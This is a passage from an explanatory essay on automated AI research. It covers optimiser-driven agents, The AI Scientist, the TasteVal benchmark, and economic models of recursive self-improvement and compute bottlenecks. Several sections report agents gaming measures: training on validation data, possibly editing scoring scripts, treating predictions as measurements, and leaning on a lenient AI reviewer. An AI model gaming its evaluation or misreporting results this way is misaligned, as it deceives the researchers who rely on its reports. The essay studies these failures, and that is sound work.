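Bolder changes often fail. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists the changes an agent tried in order to improve an image network. The agent discarded most of them, including a new form of attention that lowered ImageNet accuracy by 14.72 points. One of the few changes it kept raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.79%, a gain small enough to be noise.

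### Giving the agent an optimiser as a tool

If language models know useful facts but search unsystematically, an agent could leave the statistics to a dedicated program. Brunzema and colleagues built Sara, an agent that controls a Bayesian optimiser through typed commands. Before each trial, Sara can check how well the optimiser's model fits the results so far, what score it predicts for a configuration, or which configuration the optimiser would test next. Sara can also narrow the search ranges, replace the rule for choosing trials, or turn a goal into a limit, for instance by requiring a network to stay below a certain size. Sara then accepts, changes or ignores the optimiser's proposal.

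Centaur shows a language model the state of CMA-ES at times fixed in advance, whereas in Sara the agent decides when to consult the optimiser and how to set it up. If people chose poor ranges at the start, the agent can correct them during the search. The optimiser stores raw results separately from the goals and limits, so it can reuse all earlier trials after such a change.

Brunzema's group first tested Sara on standard mathematical functions, with ten searches per method. They had to rename the variables and move the optimum. Without these changes, the language model recognised some of the functions and solved them on the first attempt. With them, Sara did about as well as Ax, an established Bayesian optimisation package, and slightly better on one problem with 20 variables. Centaur and LLAMBO did much worse, sometimes worse than random sampling.

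Centaur's poor results here are consistent with its success on the autoresearch script. A language model has a lot of knowledge about training Transformers but none about a disguised mathematical function, and Centaur lets it overrule CMA-ES in both cases. Each hybrid also performed best in the study that its own designers ran.

Sara's advantage came mainly in the early trials. When the agents received a description of a neural network to tune, Sara and LLAMBO both found good settings early, but Sara, LLAMBO and Ax finished with very similar scores. Early gains are valuable if each trial takes days, because a developer may have time for only a few.

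The agent also needed careful instructions. In early experiments it sometimes let the optimiser make every decision, or ran a series of trials without checking the results between them. Occasionally it entered the optimiser's predictions as if they were measurements. Brunzema and colleagues added rules against these errors, but they could not completely stop the agent from running trials in batches. They think this habit comes from the language model's training as a coding assistant, which rewards finishing in few steps.

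### Larger systems

Companies are now building systems that run many such loops at once. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next idea. The system follows many lines of research in parallel over long periods. The company reports new records on three benchmarks: training a language model within a fixed budget, training a small model as fast as possible, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics processors.

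Like autoresearch, all three benchmarks have a clear numerical target that people chose. In a conference talk, Recursive's Richard Socher (2026) distinguishes short optimisation runs on nanochat from the self-improving research systems that the company hopes to build.

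## Why is such search narrower than automated AI research?

In automated search, people choose the goal, the measure of success and what the program may change. Automated AI research is broader because AI carries out the whole process, including those decisions. The AI Scientist, a system of language models that writes complete papers on machine learning, comes closer to this. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works and how its papers did in peer review.

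The table compares it with three kinds of search, stage by stage:

| Stage | Classical HPO | NAS | Code-editing agent | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People | Program, within a field that people name |
| Framing it as something to test | People | People | People | Program |
| Setting the measure of success | People | People | People | Program for the experiments, people for the finished paper |
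| Proposing ideas | Program, from listed values | Program, from listed parts | Program | Program |
| Writing code | People | People | Program | Program |
| Running trials | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Explaining results | People | People | Mostly people | Program |
| Deciding what to do next | Program for the next trial, people for the next project | Program for the next trial, people for the next project | Program for the next trial, people for the next project | Program within a project, people between projects |

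In the first three columns of the table, the program works mainly in the middle of the project. The work at either end can matter just as much. For instance, an optimiser found good values for AlphaGo's settings, but people noticed the pattern in those values and rewrote a formula because of it. The columns also overlap in practice. Sara, the agent that controls a Bayesian optimiser, can change the search ranges, which is part of framing the question.

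### The AI Scientist

A user starts The AI Scientist by naming a subfield of machine learning. The system then works through four phases:

1. A language model builds up a collection of ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. The system writes code, runs the experiments and plots the results.
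3. It writes a paper from its notes and plots, and searches the database again for work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer, also built from language models, marks the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS.

In one version, the system modifies working code that people supply for a simple experiment. The more independent version writes its own code and divides the second phase into four stages: getting a basic version running, tuning the hyperparameters, testing its main idea, and finally changing or removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. Hyperparameter optimisation, which is all that a program like TPE does, is therefore one stage of one phase in this system.

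Each stage resembles an evolutionary search over scripts. The system usually extends a promising script and sometimes repairs a broken one. At the end of the stage, a language model compares the scripts and picks one as the starting point for the next stage.

Lu and colleagues tested the independent version by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-written paper that passed. The paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had failed to work.

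The workshop accepted one of The AI Scientist's three papers. It accepted 70% of all submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for it. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit them, so the system would probably have a lower success rate on its own.

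Lu and colleagues list common failures of the system, including underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the idea correctly, and inaccurate citations. The system used 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The papers' scores from the automated reviewer rose with each generation of models, so the workshop result is a poor guide to what the same system could do with the models of late 2026.

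### Can language models design experiments?

A finished paper depends on ideas, coding and writing, so a low mark doesn't show which of these was weak. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the choice and interpretation of experiments. The human or AI being tested, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports the results. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so better programming can't explain a difference between Researchers.

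TasteVal has eight unpublished tasks, such as training a small language model or selecting its training data. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task, and used the best attempt on each as the human baseline.

Attempts are compared by the computation needed to reach the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, mostly for salary. The best available model's multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

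Progress was slower when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took to reach. That quality doubled only every 14.6 months, and the pace did not increase. A model can raise its compute multiplier by matching the expert's score sooner, even if it improves the result very little after that.

Automated search shares some of the models' weaknesses. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Older models such as o1 often got one solution working and then only tuned its hyperparameters.

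To see how original the experiments were, Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that the AI models chose to submit. Newer models were more likely to combine several published methods or modify one of them, but none of the 540 solutions contained a part that was new to the literature. No human solution contained one either, which weakens the evidence for a gap between AI and people. Of the human solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one.

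The tasks also gave the models a fast and reliable score. On four tasks, the researchers hid the measure and the validation data and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Still, it suggests that the models' success depended partly on someone else having built the measure.

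### Open-ended questions

Much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other was about detecting data that differs from a model's training data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of language-model use and rented graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

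They rejected both, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand, nine had expected errors that the agents couldn't fix, so the engineering went better than most had predicted.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with sensible hypotheses, often close to the original authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the experimental design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text instead of changing the design. Both agents spent less than half of their language-model budgets.

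The test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis's group repeated one of the two questions with a different agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. However, Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of only 0.84 in TasteVal, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5, so newer models may do better on open-ended questions too.

In November 2026, three members of the same group described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They cite the two rejected papers as their first results on open-ended tasks. Those results are enough to establish a gap, but to show that it is growing, they would need to repeat the test with successive models, which they plan to do.

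Choosing the question may be a particular weakness of AI models. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political economy studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. People don't always agree on what is worth studying. Anthropic recorded which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

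### Why a fixed measure can mislead

A program that optimises a measure will exploit any flaw in it. Suppose one candidate in 100 gets a very high score through a mistake, such as a network that is given the test answers as input. A candidate picked at random has a 1% chance of being flawed. A search that tests N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score picks a flawed one with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% for 10 trials, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. A longer search can therefore produce a worse result.

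In TasteVal, each attempt had a list of rules, and the researchers checked for violations afterwards. A third of the invalid submissions had trained on the validation data, which raises the validation score without improving the model. The newest models broke no rules in their final submissions, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful instructions and task design.

An optimiser that can only choose a learning rate between 0.001 and 0.1 has few ways to score well without improving the model. It can still overfit the validation data by luck, but it can't edit the script that calculates the score. An agent that writes code might be able to edit that script, so the larger search space that lets it find new ideas also gives it more ways to exploit mistakes.

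A measure for whole research papers is harder to protect, because nobody can calculate a paper's quality. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers did, with a balanced accuracy of 66% on papers from 2025. But it accepted 52% of the papers the conference rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. A program that revised its paper until this reviewer accepted it would often stop too early.

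Something similar happened in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents could consult several AI reviewers. One was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

Human researchers also optimise for flawed measures, as the long competition over small gains on CIFAR-10 suggests, but they can decide that a benchmark is no longer useful and replace it. Yang's group did this when they compared searched networks with random ones from the same search space. None of the search programs they tested could have replaced the measure, because it was one of the programs' inputs.

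### The missing feedback loop

An architecture search program cannot use a better image classifier to improve its search. The controller behind NASNet learned from the accuracy of its networks but never used the networks, so NASNet-A's ability to recognise photographs did not help it design the next one. Zoph and Le's recurrent cell might have been an exception, since their controller was itself a recurrent network and could have used the cell. But nearly all the computation went into training candidates, so a slightly better controller would have saved little computation.

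When a language model proposes the experiments, a better language model can run the next search. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a small example of this loop. Whether such a loop accelerates progress depends on its strength, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model needs less computation to reach the same ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. With a fixed number of people and computers, progress accelerates by itself if

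a + b × c > 1.

A 1% gain in efficiency directly changes yearly improvement by a%, where a is below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. The gain also acts through AI by raising AI capabilities by b%, and each 1% gain in capabilities raises yearly improvement by c%.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. If researchers use only classical search, better AI models don't improve the search, so c = 0. The total is 0.5, and the percentage growth rate slows over time. If c = 1, AI contributes to its own improvement, but the total is 0.9 and growth still slows. The total passes 1 only when c exceeds 1.25. AI can therefore help improve AI without causing growth to accelerate.

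Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. They think it has been rising recently. Both figures are very uncertain, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

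### The limit on speed

Automating one stage of a project can speed it up only so much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 10 go to tuning. If tuning becomes free, 90 days remain, so the project runs 100/90 = 1.11 times as fast. In general, if a stage takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It allows a large speedup if AI takes over most stages. If choosing the question takes 5 of the 100 days and everything else becomes instant, the project runs 20 times as fast. It can't go any faster until that remaining stage speeds up too, although the stage looks unimportant today.

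METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a test in which people used AI for a single stage, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If such work takes up 30% of a project, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/1.8) ≈ 1.15.

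The formula assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way. When tuning takes less of their time, they may do far more of it. Melis and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM, which nobody would have done by hand, and the result changed their view of which network was better. A calculation of time saved leaves out the benefit of a better answer.

The share p is also hard to measure. A researcher can read papers or write code while a tuning program runs, so 10 days of tuning may delay a project by much less than 10 days. Automating tuning then saves less time than the formula gives.

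### Could experiments become the bottleneck?

Automated search saves researchers' time by running more trials. Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800 architectures without anyone having to think of them, but it needed 800 GPUs for a month. If AI systems could do all the thinking in AI research, they might produce far more ideas while the number of chips for testing them stayed the same.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research group Forethought examined a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI software at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson's estimates, like earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, put the parameter *a* below 1 for past software progress. On these estimates, progress from human research alone would not have accelerated, so an explosion would depend on AI's contribution.

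How much AI can contribute with a fixed number of chips depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort F, which in the case where compute K and cognitive labour L have equal weight is

F = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

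If K and L both start at 1 and labour (L) then rises 100-fold, as it might with AI researchers, research effort rises about 35-fold when σ = 2.58. It rises only 1.98-fold when σ = 0.5, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. As σ approaches 0, extra labour stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu then work out when an explosion is possible. In their model, φ measures how the pace of progress depends on the quality of existing algorithms, and λ measures how well extra research effort turns into progress. An explosion requires φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1, and φ > 1 if σ is below 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, only the first condition holds. They consider the second condition implausible because, if it held, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI's help.

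One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. As chips got cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

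The data can't show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

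The history of automated search offers some evidence that ideas can replace compute. Weight sharing and μP let researchers avoid most full-size trials. But small trials sometimes picked the wrong design, as with the Evolved Transformer, and researchers still had to train large models to discover this. Whitfill and Wu allow for small experiments in their second model and show that if the usefulness of these experiments stays fixed, the conditions for an intelligence explosion don't change. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

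NAS papers can't be used to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and human labour, for AI research in general. They carefully record GPU-days but rarely report how long people spent designing the search, and estimating σ requires both. Most of the trials also used far less compute than training a modern language model does.

TasteVal's results bear on the same debate, because an AI model that needs half as much computation per result effectively doubles the supply of chips for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their trend with the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues. They calculated that if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would be self-sustaining for most plausible values of the economic model's other main parameter. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining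 for at most half of the plausible range, and for none of it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation, since their tasks use a single chip and give quick, reliable scores.

### A first step or a different kind of tool?

One view is that HPO and NAS were early steps towards automated AI research, since all of these systems propose something, test it and use the result to choose what to try next. Over time, the search space grew from lists of settings to network cells, short programs and arbitrary code, and The AI Scientist extended the same loop to hypotheses. The solutions in TasteVal show a similar progression, from weak attempts that mostly tuned existing recipes to stronger ones that combined and modified published methods, with no obvious break between the two.

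On this view, the remaining stages of research are the next to be added to the search space. In the University of British Columbia's announcement *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, hopes for communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on earlier ones. Such communities would also provide the feedback loop that classical search lacks.

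The opposing view is that research judgement is a different kind of ability from search. A search starts with a fixed question and measure, and running it faster or with more candidates doesn't help with choosing either one. Kirgis and colleagues group autoresearch and AlphaEvolve with other tests that are scored automatically. They argue that improving a number step by step can't lead agents to a good set of hypotheses or show them that a whole approach has failed. The agents in their study could run any experiment but still made poor use of the results.

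The automation of proposing changes, writing code and running trials has developed continuously from random search to present agents, and its improvement is well documented. Classical search never attempted to choose a research question or a measure, so progress on the first group of stages is weak evidence about these. The language models that made agents better at coding may also make them better at judgement, but that improvement would come from better language models, not from more search.

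How much the disagreement matters in practice depends on how AI improves. If most progress comes from many small gains on clear targets, such as lower loss or faster code, search-like systems could automate much of it without good judgement about new questions, but they could not if progress depends on occasional new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier work is of each kind.

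### Where to draw the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, all three treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. A company applying such a policy has to distinguish a model that automates research from one that runs a very good hyperparameter search, even though both may produce improvements without human help.

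Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. HPO meets this standard for choosing settings but not for research as a whole. A company might reach the standard and still employ people, for example because of regulation. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate threshold that full automation doesn't guarantee, because the feedback loop must also be strong enough.

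They also list figures that companies could publish without giving away their methods. These include how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, what share of technical advances AI produced, and how the company divides research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models as researchers. The spending figures would replace the crudest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's estimate, that research always uses a third as much compute as training.

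The share of advances that come from programs needs a careful definition. Suppose a new model includes 20 settings that an optimiser improved and one new architecture that a person invented. If each counts as one advance, a program produced 20 of the 21, or 95%, and a company that tuned its models with Vizier could have reported a similar figure in 2017. Weighting each advance by how much computation it saves would help, but gains that depended on people's choice of search space would still count as the program's. A separate count for each stage of research would be more informative, because classical search could not have increased the share of questions and measures chosen by AI.
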